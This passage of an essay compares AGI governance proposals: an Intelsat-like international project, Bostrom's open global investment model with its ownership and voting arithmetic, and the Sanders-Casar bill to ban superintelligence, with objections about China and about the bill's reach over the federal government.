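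Another difference, which matters more for power, is that Intelsat needed ground stations in its members' territory, so the United States could not run a global system without their consent. An AGI project with all its data centres in the United States would not need other members' territory. Once the US government no longer needed the allies' chips, it could ignore a vote or seize the project. Placing some of the data centres in other member countries would make this harder, but would also create more sites to guard.

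In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Will MacAskill argues that most of the benefit of such a project would come from having a monopoly on AGI and a safeguard against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would allow time for safety, but only if China stopped too or was far behind. Including China would do more to reduce racing and the risk of war, but it would mean sharing the most sensitive technology with the main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on anything comparable for atomic energy in 1946.

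### Open global investment

As an alternative to a national project, Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more private companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Each country's ownership would be capped, perhaps at 20%.

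Foreign shareholders would benefit if the company succeeded, so they would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Powerful American shareholders would have a reason to oppose nationalisation. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its promise. Bostrom does not expect this to make rivals give up their own AI projects, but hopes it would make those projects smaller or less urgent.

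Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92.

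The difference is fairly small, and owning shares does not guarantee much control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread as well as shares, but the people who now control the companies would have to give up some of their votes. In one version of his plan, the government favours a single company and holds back its competitors, which would concentrate power much as a national project would.

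Bostrom accepts that AI could advance too quickly for ordinary regulation. The government might then have to place officials inside the company or form a partnership with it. That would be close to the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects, except that the company would have foreign shareholders. Bostrom's proposal would be easy to start because leading developers already have many investors. But the US government now restricts even the chips that Chinese companies can rent, so it is unlikely to let China buy a large voting stake in an American AGI developer.

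### A ban or a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the race by law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or releasing superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a way to review models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

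Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale. The later definition covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Regulators would still have a difficult job, because to prevent the development of superintelligence they would have to predict what a model could do before anyone finished training it.

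The usual objection is that China would carry on. Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised it in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) against another Sanders proposal, a moratorium on new data centres, which it said would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Reason also opposes government control of AI and wants developers to train models to respect people's liberty. Sanders answers that even Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Inspectors could check that treaty by counting missiles, but telling what a chip is computing is harder than counting chips.

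If the United States alone paused, its lead would probably shrink by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. But most estimates of the lead are between four and nine months, so a pause of several years would probably let China catch up unless it also agreed to pause.

The bill is unlikely to become law while Trump is president. He told the United Nations on 22 September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was referring to "superintelligence", but used the word to mean AI in general. Democrats take control of Congress in January but will not have enough votes of their own to override a veto.

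A ban could even lead to a national project if it applied only to companies. The sponsors' summary says that no "person or entity" may build superintelligence, but does not mention the government. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government. A future administration could therefore argue that the ban does not apply to it, unless Congress explicitly included federal agencies.
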